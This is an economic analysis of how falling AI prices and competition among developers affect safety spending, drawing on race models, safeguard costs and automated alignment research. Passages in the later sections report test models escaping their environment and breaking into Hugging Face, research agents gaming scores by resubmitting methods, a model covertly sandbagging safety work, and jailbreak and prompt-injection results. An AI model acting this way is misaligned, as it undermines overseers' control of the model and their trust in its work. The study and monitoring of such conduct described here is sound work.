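A cleaner comparison would use a price cut on a model that did not change, such as OpenAI's July 2026 cut to GPT-5.6 Luna. If rivals with models close to release then shortened their testing, falling prices would more likely be the cause. After that cut, Anthropic gave METR ten business days for both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which shows no obvious shortening. But METR did not say how long it had for Mythos 5 in June, so there is no comparable figure from before the cut. The two causes can't be separated until developers publish how long they tested each model themselves and when the final version was ready.

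## What cheaper inputs do when developers race, and who joins

When computing gets cheaper, every developer can buy more of it. A developer that spent the saving on testing would have a safer model, but its rivals might spend theirs on better models and take its customers. A developer that fears being overtaken will feel this pressure even if its margins are wide and its products have long lives.

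Economists model this situation as a race in which developers divide their resources between getting ahead and being careful, and a disaster at one company hurts them all. In all of these models, competition can make developers careless, but the effects of cheaper inputs and additional rivals vary by model.

### Cheaper computing for everyone

The model closest to the question is the one by Jensen and colleagues. Each developer buys computing at a given price and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s), with these results:

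p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is the system's performance, and s is the odds that it causes no disaster. If s is 9, the odds are 9 to 1, a 90 percent chance of safety. A and B measure how productive safety work and performance work are. The exponents α and β set how much extra computing helps. With an exponent of 0.5, four times the computing doubles the result.

The exponent θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, and so determines the size of the safety tax. If θ is 1, doubling a system's performance halves its odds of safety unless the developer adds safety computing. If θ is 0, performance doesn't affect the odds of safety. θ could be negative in a market such as self-driving cars, where customers are unlikely to buy a product that isn't both capable and safe.

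The developers compete for a single prize of fixed size. Developer i's chance of winning is its share of total performance:

chance of winning = p_i / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n)

If two equal developers both double their performance, each still has an even chance of winning. If only one does, the other's chance drops to one in three. Both therefore have a reason to keep buying computing power to improve performance, even though their purchases largely cancel out. If a disaster occurs, no one gets the prize and everyone is harmed.

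For identical developers, cheaper computing lowers safety exactly when θ is greater than α/β. Putting the first equation into the second shows why:

s = (A / B^θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both kinds of computing by c, its odds change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). The extra safety computing multiplies the odds by c^α, and the extra performance divides them by c^(θβ). The odds fall if θβ is larger than α.

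Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds of no disaster start at 9 to 1, and the price of computing falls by three quarters. A developer that keeps its budget and its split unchanged gets four times as much computing for both performance and safety, and its performance doubles. The extra safety computing would double the odds to 18 to 1, but the higher performance lowers them. At θ = 1 the two effects cancel and the odds stay at 9 to 1. At θ = 1.5 they end at about 6.4 to 1, so the chance of disaster rises from 10 to 13.6 percent. At θ = 0.5 they end at about 12.7 to 1, and the chance of disaster falls to 7.3 percent.

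The same example shows that safety spending is a poor measure of safety. When θ is 1.5, the developer needs eight times as much safety computing to stay at 9 to 1, which costs twice as much as before even at the lower price. When θ is 0.5, it needs only twice as much computing, at half the previous total cost. A developer could therefore halve its safety budget without becoming more dangerous if θ is 0.5, or keep its budget constant and become more dangerous if θ is 1.5.

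Real developers might not scale both uses equally. Jensen and colleagues let each developer choose its best response to the other and solved for the outcome by computer. They checked the rule at many parameter values but did not prove it. The model also has no customers and no price for AI, so it covers pressure from rivals but not from shrinking margins.

### Better algorithms are a different case

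An algorithm that gets more performance from the same computing raises B but not X_s, so no added safety work offsets the higher performance. The table continues the example and shows the odds before the developer changes how it divides its computing.

| Odds of no disaster, to 1 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Four times the computing for both purposes | 12.7 | 9.0 | 6.4 |
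| An algorithm that doubles performance only | 6.4 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Algorithms that double the output of both | 12.7 | 9.0 | 6.4 |

Performance doubles in each of the last three rows. Cheaper computing lowers the odds only if θ is above 1, while a performance-only algorithm lowers them whenever θ is above zero. With that algorithm and θ = 1, the developer would need four times as much safety computing to restore its original odds, and chips would be no cheaper.

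This matters because, on Gundlach and colleagues' figures, better algorithms have lowered AI prices more than cheaper hardware has. The comparison is loose, since those figures cover the cost of running models and the race is about developing them. Many algorithms also make safety tests cheaper to run, which moves the example to the last row. The worrying case is an advance in capability that safety researchers can't use.

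### When one developer has a large cost advantage

Some developers pay less for computing than others. Jensen and colleagues find that if one developer's price falls far enough while its rival's doesn't change, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%.

This follows from the contest formula. When a developer is level with its only rival, doubling its performance raises its chance of winning from 50 to 67 percent. When it already has nine times its rival's performance, doubling raises its chance only from 90 to about 95 percent. A developer that far ahead has little to gain from more performance but would still lose the prize in a disaster, so it does better to use its cheap computing for safety. Its rival has little chance of winning.

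The result holds only when the advantage is very large. As one developer's price falls, safety at first gets worse unless θ is low, for much the same reason as when everyone's price falls. Jensen and colleagues also examined a race in which one developer was twice as productive as the other at performance work, and looked at what happened when they halved the price for one of the two. When θ was very high, the safest choice was to give neither a discount.

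It also assumes that performance decides who wins but not how much the winner gets. If a better model brings in more revenue, even a developer with no serious rival has a reason to keep improving performance.

An experiment gives some support to the idea that a modest gap is dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race in which unsafe development was faster and helped them catch up. Players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose it, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. The participants were playing a simplified game rather than managing AI companies, but if companies behave similarly, a discount that helps the leader pull slightly ahead could make the follower more reckless before it makes the leader more careful.

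Nobody appears to have measured θ, so we can't use the model to determine whether cheaper computing has made AI development safer or more dangerous so far. Jensen and colleagues cite one hopeful sign, an experiment by Bai and colleagues in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew, but it covers only everyday harms. For hacking, θ is probably above zero, since Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Sonnet 5.5 once it became capable enough to need them. Estimating θ would require data on how much safety work each generation of models needed to reach the same level of risk, which developers don't publish.

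### When racing developers stop

In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer makes only one decision, whereas real companies watch one another and can change course. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Every step forward could set off a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

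A firm wants to continue as long as the next step would raise its profit by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race goes no further than the level of technology at which another step isn't worth the risk, even to a firm whose rival has stopped at that level. A firm that gets there can safely stop because it knows its rival will notice and stop too.

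In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms sell the same product and use better technology to cut their unit costs. The table applies their formula to three markets, assuming that each 1 percent cut in unit cost carries a 0.5 percent chance of disaster.

| Highest price any buyer would pay | Starting unit cost | Starting price | Starting gross margin | Most the firms cut costs before stopping |
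| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | $1.00 | $2.33 | 57% | 44% |
| $8 | $1.00 | $3.33 | 70% | 11% |
| $5 | $0.50 | $2.00 | 75% | None |

In the first market, a firm that cuts its cost by 1 percent raises its profit by about 1 percent, twice the added chance of disaster, so both firms keep cutting. In the third, the same cut raises profit by only about 0.44 percent, so neither firm takes the risk. Firms with wide margins stop cutting earlier because a further saving adds a smaller percentage to the profit they could lose in a disaster.

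If chips or other inputs get cheaper for outside reasons, the firms move from the first row toward the third, and the race ends sooner. This happens because the firms keep part of the saving. When the unit cost falls by 50 cents, the price falls by only 33 cents, so the margin grows. A price war that shrank the margin could have the opposite effect. The example covers only how far the firms go, not how much they spend on safety.

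The outcome is much worse if firms learn about each other's decisions slowly. A firm that stops then falls behind while its unaware rival keeps racing, so the danger remains. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster strikes. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is likely to be a fanatic that would never stop. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither firm wants to change) ends in disaster.

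A second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, and capability can advance faster. Disaster is possible whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, so pausing development doesn't end the danger until safety catches up. Firms can avoid all risk by advancing only as fast as safety does, which the paper calls pacing.

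Whether they do depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a firm developing at full speed increases its own profit by 20 percent a year and reduces its rival's by 10 percent, and safety advances at half of full speed. If being ahead of safety carries a constant risk of disaster, the model gives three outcomes:

| Yearly risk while ahead of safety | What the two firms can do in equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
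| Below 5% | Race, but not pace together indefinitely |
| 5% to 10% | Either race or pace |
| Above 10% | Pace, but not always race |

At full speed, the two firms' joint profits would grow 10 percent a year. Pacing halves that growth, so it costs them 5 percentage points a year. If the risk is below 5 percent, both firms do better by racing. Between 5 and 10 percent, both would prefer to pace together, but each would rather race than slow down alone. Above 10 percent, a firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

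Cheaper inputs could make racing more or less attractive. If they speed up safety research, pacing becomes easier because the firms give up less growth by keeping to its speed. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, the two cutoffs would drop to 2.5 and 5 percent. If cheaper inputs instead make each advance in capability more profitable, the cutoffs rise and racing becomes more attractive.

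Secrecy also encourages racing. A firm that stops pacing itself gets a longer head start if it can build models internally before rivals see them. In the middle range of risk, pacing may therefore last only if rivals see models soon after they are built.

### More rivals, and the case of open source

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has some level of skill and can trade caution for speed, and the winner's caution determines the chance of disaster. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. Information can also increase the danger, because a team that knows its rivals are close behind has more reason to cut corners than one that is unsure.

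In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms do better when they can see each other. The results differ because the information arrives at different times. Teams in the 2016 model learn where they stand and then make a single choice, so they can't reward a rival's caution. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival that slows down by slowing down too.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed and less into safety, so the risk rises.

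They also find that cheaper inputs, by giving every firm more resources, always speed up development, but the effect on risk reverses when the number of firms passes a critical level. With few competitors, more resources can make the outcome safer, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Above the critical level, firms keep racing even though each expects to lose from the technology's arrival, because a catastrophe caused by another firm would hurt them anyway and they might as well try to win.

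In Jensen and colleagues' model, by contrast, the direction of the effect depends on θ, not on a critical number of firms. Both results could hold in part, but someone deciding whether cheap computing is dangerous would look at different facts depending on which model they trusted.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a race through what he calls the takeoff period. It starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up. A lab (an AI developer) agrees to one more month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by at least

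N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from.

With three labs, the required reduction is 8.3 percent a month, and 7.5 percentage points of that come from the contest for the prize. If the labs chose a common speed to maximize their joint profit, the required reduction would be only 0.25 percent a month.

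| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Labs with a common speed | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures illustrate the logic and are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing on research. The jump between two and four labs also depends on this version's assumption that a new lab doesn't increase the industry's total danger at a given speed. If each lab adds its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, though the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated.

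When cheap inputs draw in new developers, the result looks more like Gan's experiment than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues', because each newcomer brings its own computing rather than taking it from a fixed pool.

Gan's most surprising result is that complete open source would slow labs to the pace they would choose together. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so hurrying would not improve any lab's chance at the prize. Each finding would also advance all the labs at once, so each lab would bear the full danger of its own research.

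Actual open releases are a long way from that. Gan points out that they arrive late, that labs keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can use what others publish. Developers may also publish a model's weights but say little about how they made it. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed, so open releases help followers catch up without removing the leader's reason to hurry.

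The models also differ on whether one cautious company can slow the rest. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals should slow down when one company credibly commits to caution. In Gan's, they may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. When one of the three labs adopts the common speed, the other two cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and that drop is about a quarter of what all three would achieve together.

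The two models also differ on the effect of better safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it makes pacing easier. In Gan's, labs use some of the added safety to go faster. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs didn't react, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs raise their research share to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent, about three quarters of the reduction they would have had without reacting.

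### Who can afford to join

Jensen and colleagues model a fixed number of developers and suggest studying the entry of new developers in future work. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) addresses entry. It describes two effects of a fall in the cost of training a model to a given level of capability. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach that level. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, can reach a higher level with the money it has.

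Suppose it costs $1 billion to train the best model, and the cost of reaching any given level of capability then falls tenfold. A company with $100 million can now build what only the leader could build before. The leader, still spending $1 billion, can build something that would previously have cost $10 billion. The newcomer still has only a tenth of the leader's budget, so cheaper training doesn't by itself close the gap in capability.

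Falling costs shorten the time a smaller developer needs to reach the leader's current level of capability. If the cost of that level falls threefold a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches it in about two years. If the cost falls tenfold a year, it takes one. For a dangerous ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon, that is the time available to discover the danger and prepare for it. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore argue that the largest developers should test for new dangers and share what they find, because they will usually encounter them first, and that governments should prepare for those abilities to spread.

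More developers can mean more danger even if all are equally careful. In one version of Jensen and colleagues' model, every developer can cause a disaster independently. If each has a 10 percent risk of doing so, the chance of at least one disaster is 19 percent with two developers and 41 percent with five. In the other version, only the winner can cause a disaster, so additional developers matter only if they change how carefully everyone behaves. The first version better fits a failure that could escape from any laboratory, while the second would fit a danger that comes only with the most advanced system.

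The number of developers depends on who counts as one. Gan's scenario has three frontier companies. Five model developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia signed a White House safety accord in September 2026. None is Chinese. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, looked instead at usage of frontier models and found it spread over a dozen providers. On the index that American antitrust agencies use, where 10,000 is a monopoly, usage scored about 1,150, the same as a market with just under nine companies of equal size. The agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

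Counting developers by usage can overstate how many are near the frontier, because a company can have many users without having a model near the frontier. A single measurement also can't show whether falling costs have brought in more developers. Suppliers may also limit entry, since a newcomer with enough money might still not get enough chips. Akimitsu finds that three companies make essentially all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and a single company does close to 90 percent of the advanced packaging.

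Cheaper training has kept followers close. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, and Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In Gan's race model, a three-month lead would make a lab only about 1.25 times as likely to win as a given rival, compared with 2.5 times for a one-year lead. So small a lead is far from the safe dominance in Jensen and colleagues' model. Rivals' cheap open-weight models also limit what the leader can charge.

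### How careful the newcomers are

New entrants matter more if they are less careful than the companies already in the race. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of several DeepSeek models. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. DeepSeek has since released its V4 models, which may behave differently. The center also belongs to a government that sees Chinese AI companies as competitors, but the gap is too wide for small differences in method to explain.

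Company-wide practices show a similar split. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, graded eight developers in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta, xAI and Z.ai) received a D or lower. The grades draw heavily on what companies disclose, so a secretive company can score badly even if it is careful.

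Low budgets are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Meta and xAI have spent enormous sums on computing and scored about as badly as the Chinese companies. All five were trying to catch up, which fits the experiment in which players who had fallen behind took more risks. But they also differ from the top three in the laws they face, their managers and how long they have worked on safety. Even good grades are limited evidence of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds little evidence on how well those measures work over time.

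Training a model to refuse harmful requests also prevents less harm when its weights are released than when the model is closed. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, and can run it without the filters that a closed developer puts around its own service. A low-cost entrant that competes by giving its weights away therefore has less reason to spend money on this training, however wide its profit margins are.

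## What safety work costs and how much developers spend on it

A developer that wants safe models must pay for computing power to do much of the work. Its filters are mostly small AI models, its tests consist of models answering questions or doing tasks, and AI agents now run some of its safety research. If these costs fell as fast as the price of AI itself, safety would remain as affordable as before. Some have fallen even faster. But more capable models also need more checking, and people still do a large part of the work.

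### Checks on every request

Suppose a safety check costs $0.50 per million tokens. If the price of a million tokens falls from $10 to $2 and the check's cost stays the same, the check's share of the price rises from 5 percent to 25 percent. If the price instead falls fivefold a year and the check's cost falls threefold, the share rises from 5 percent to about 8 percent after one year, 14 percent after two and 23 percent after three.

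Such checks can quickly get much cheaper. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers for dangerous material. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version raised computing costs by 23.7 percent, and its successor, about a year later, raised them by roughly 1 percent. The share of harmless requests wrongly blocked also fell, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent.

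Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7 percent figure in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) by sampling 1,000 exchanges from the Claude.ai website and counting the tokens each classifier would have read and written.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps between the two versions. The two middle percentages in the table are calculated from the savings ratios the paper reports.

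| Design | Cost of the classifiers | Added to the cost of the main model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | Starting point | 23.7% |
| One larger classifier that reads both together | 50% higher | About 36% |
| A small classifier screens everything and passes on what looks suspicious | 5.4 times lower | About 7% |
| The first screen reuses the main model's own computation | 8 times lower again | About 1% |

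Only part of the saving came from general progress in AI. Replacing the large classifier with one built on a newer model, which Anthropic could run more efficiently, cut the cost threefold by itself. Most of the rest came from ideas specific to safety. In the third design, the small classifier costs about a third as much as the large one and passes on only a tenth of the traffic to it. In the last design, the first check costs almost nothing because a very simple detector uses numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer.

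Cheaper chips lower the cost of the classifiers and the main model alike, so they don't explain any of the fall from 24 percent to 1 percent. The classifiers therefore got cheaper considerably faster than the model they guard, while the crowding-out claim depends on the opposite.

The 1 percent figure is for Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model, and the same filter would add a larger percentage to the cost of a small one. Researchers at Anthropic calculated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25 percent to the cost. If the same filter guarded a model a fifth as expensive as Sonnet, it would add 125 percent. Filtering therefore becomes relatively more expensive when a price war drives customers toward small models. A detector that reuses the main model's computation largely avoids this problem, because it shrinks along with the model.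 The best method the researchers tried adds as much computation as one more layer of the network, which is a little over 1 percent for a model with 80 layers.

Achieving the low running cost also took a lot of work. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, and testers spent over 1,700 hours trying to break the defenses. Suppose such a project costs $20 million and reduces the overhead from 24 percent to 1 percent. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on serving customers would save $230 million a year. One that spends $20 million a year would save $4.6 million and need over four years to recover the project's cost, by which time it would have replaced its models many times.

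Small developers can use safety tools that others release for free. For example, OpenAI has published the weights of two models that read a written policy and judge whether a text breaks it. OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that a conventional classifier has to learn the policy from thousands of examples that people have labeled, and needs retraining when the policy changes. The new models replace that labor with computing, so cheaper AI should directly reduce the cost of this kind of safeguard. OpenAI warns that the models can be slow and expensive to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

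### More to check

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that safety reasoning had taken up to 16 percent of total computing in some recent launches, and its overhead shows no sign of falling to 1 percent. The company often starts with strict rules and a lot of checking, then adjusts the rules as it learns how people use the model. If a model lasts only eight weeks, OpenAI has less time to reduce the computing it spends on safety, unless what it learned also applies to the next model.

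In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system, added the next month, that monitors its models during training and testing. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to AI investigators, which use more computing to examine the model's reasoning and the whole sequence of its actions. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors.

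| | Safeguard | Published overhead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers | 23.7% of the model's computing cost |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's safety reasoning, in some launches | Up to 16% of total computing |
| January 2026 | Anthropic's second-generation classifiers | About 1%, for Claude Opus 4 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring of models in training and testing | About 20% of the computing monitored |

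These figures come from two companies and have different denominators, so they don't form a trend. But they suggest why a developer's total bill can rise while each check gets cheaper. Like Anthropic's system, OpenAI's new one runs cheap detectors before expensive ones, but it has to follow an agent through a long task and look for a danger that weaker models hardly posed. In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, this would correspond to a high θ, meaning that each gain in performance requires much more safety work.

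OpenAI initially paid for the monitoring itself. A spokesperson said the cost reflected internal research and customers would not pay for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company did not disclose what share of its computing it monitors, so the 20 percent can't be converted into a budget. In September, it extended the monitoring to customers who use GPT-6 Astra with tools such as a web browser. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

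If monitoring also adds about 20 percent to the cost of serving customers, the effect depends heavily on the developer's margin. A developer that charges $10 for a unit that costs $4 would pay another 80 cents, and its gross margin would fall from 60 to 52 percent. In a price war, a developer might charge $2.50 for a unit that costs $2, and the extra 40 cents would use up four fifths of its margin. OpenAI has started with Astra, an expensive flagship, where it can best afford the cost. A better test of the crowding-out claim is whether it would monitor a model as cheap as Luna in the same way.

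### Why testing bills have not fallen

A safety evaluation has to test the newest model at its best, the only kind of AI that has not become cheaper to run. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose. Their extreme example is ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, on which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting.

Suppose an evaluation has 200 tasks and the model attempts each one five times, for 1,000 runs in total.

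| What the evaluator tests | Tokens per run | Price per million tokens | Bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last year's best model, on last year's tasks | 1 million | $10 | $10,000 |
| A new budget model that is equally good, on the same tasks | 1 million | $1 | $1,000 |
| This year's best model, on harder tasks | 5 million | $10 | $50,000 |

The price of last year's AI capability has fallen tenfold, but the evaluator's largest expense has risen fivefold. The evaluator needs harder tasks because the newest model may pass all of last year's.

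In a short talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) pointed out that thorough and timely testing may cost on the order of millions of dollars a year, while the capabilities being tested soon become cheap enough for many people to use. At Emberson and Roodman's average rate of decline, a $3 million evaluation would cost about $230,000 after one year. But waiting for the lower price defeats the purpose of the evaluation, because the capability also becomes cheaper for anyone who wants to misuse it.

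These sums are small for a large developer. Even $10 million a year would be less than a tenth of a percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Such a company is therefore unlikely to cut its tests to save money on computing, and much more likely to cut them because they take weeks. The computing bill matters more to a small developer, or to a nonprofit that tests other companies' models without earning any revenue from them.

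Gundlach and colleagues urge evaluators to publish what their tests cost, because otherwise readers can't tell better technology from higher spending. Without knowing what complete safety evaluations cost, outsiders can't tell whether developers ran more tests in 2026 than in 2024 or just paid more for each one.

### What a pause costs

Safety measures can also delay research. In response to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models improve by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

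Little of that cost came from idle chips. On August 7, OpenAI had to move work on Astra to more secure systems after early evidence that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the combined computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

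OpenAI mainly lost time on its most important model, a loss that cheaper computing does little to reduce.

### Research by AI agents

People are the most expensive part of much safety research, so automation could cut its cost more than cheaper chips would. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents a job that alignment researchers do now, finding ways to retrain a small open-weight model to stop a particular kind of misbehavior, such as deceiving people, flattering users or giving in to jailbreaks.

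For each of ten kinds of misbehavior, the agents first surveyed earlier research. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would propose a method, write it up, train the model on one chip for about half an hour and receive a score. The agents shared their results on a forum so they could build on one another's work.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, averaged over three to five benchmarks. They used a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, so an agent couldn't win by ignoring a hard benchmark. A method that closed 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40 percent but a geometric mean of zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general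 abilities.

The top methods worked on all ten problems, including on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of the original. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

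Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. These figures exclude the cost of the chips used for training and of the people who built the benchmarks.

The comparison favors the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the people submitted an idea without seeing any results. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the chosen method is. Chen and colleagues therefore present the results as evidence for a division of labor, in which people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

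In another test, closer to what a developer would do, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The training used about 2,400 examples, while published methods for open-weight models have used hundreds of thousands or more. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit that produced the score, and the ten problems are only part of what alignment training is meant to address.

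### Where cheap research stops helping

All of this requires a reliable score. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet, and that others may appear only when an agent works for days. Each experiment on the second kind would take much longer than half an hour. They worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. That would raise the safety tax if Cotton-Barratt's argument about the order in which research is automated is right.

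Their agents also cheated, and a monitor caught them doing so in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues point out that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) describes a more serious problem. Much alignment research addresses vague questions whose answers are hard to check. Even honest AI agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer could then release a dangerous model, believing it was safe. If research gets cheaper but checking it doesn't, there will be more of this work without more people who can find its mistakes.

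Tests of AI judgment give some reason for this concern. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Random guessing would score between 40 and 60 percent about 19 times out of 20, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one below it. OpenAI reported the same month that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research, so an agent's hourly rate can understate what its work costs.

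Suppose half of a safety research budget pays for work that agents can do for a fortieth of the cost, and the other half pays for people's judgment. Automating the first half cuts the total cost by only 49 percent. A developer may be tempted instead to spend less on the second half and do far more of the first, since it produces measurable improvements cheaply. Total safety spending could then stay the same while the hardest problems got less attention.

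### What else the chips could do

When a company is short of chips, using them for safety work means giving up something else they could have done. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers, and asks which of the other two uses should be cut to do more safety research. Cutting capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also makes customers wait longer for better models. Cutting the computing that serves customers avoids this delay. If customers would gain a lot from the finished technology, they lose a lot by waiting, so the computing should come from their share. Otherwise, some should also come from capability research.

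In Gan's main scenario, racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Shifting computing power from serving customers to safety work, mostly in the early years, cuts this to 51 percent. In a milder scenario, it cuts the chance from 25 to 14 percent. Like those from Gan's other model, these figures illustrate the reasoning and are not forecasts. On this reasoning, a developer might reduce the danger considerably without slowing its capability research.

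A price war leaves a developer with less money but also makes it cheaper to use its chips for safety work. If a chip earns $3 an hour from customers, using it for safety tests costs the developer $3 an hour in lost sales. If competition halves the price of tokens, the same tests cost $1.50 an hour. The lower cost of safety work could partly offset the developer's smaller budget, but this benefit disappears if low prices attract so many customers that the developer would rather rent more chips than turn anyone away.

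### What developers disclose

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they allocate their computing, and Anthropic has published its own figures for one week. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that from July 13 to 20 safety work used about 6 percent of its computing for AI research and development, and AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent. Both percentages leave out the computing that serves customers, so safety's share of the total must have been lower, unless the filters on customers' requests also count as safety work.

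Six percent can be a large amount when the total is growing fast. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and development, and safety got 6 percent of that half, safety would get $1.2 billion a year, nearly three times what Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2023. Even if research and development took only a fifth, safety would get more than the 2023 total.

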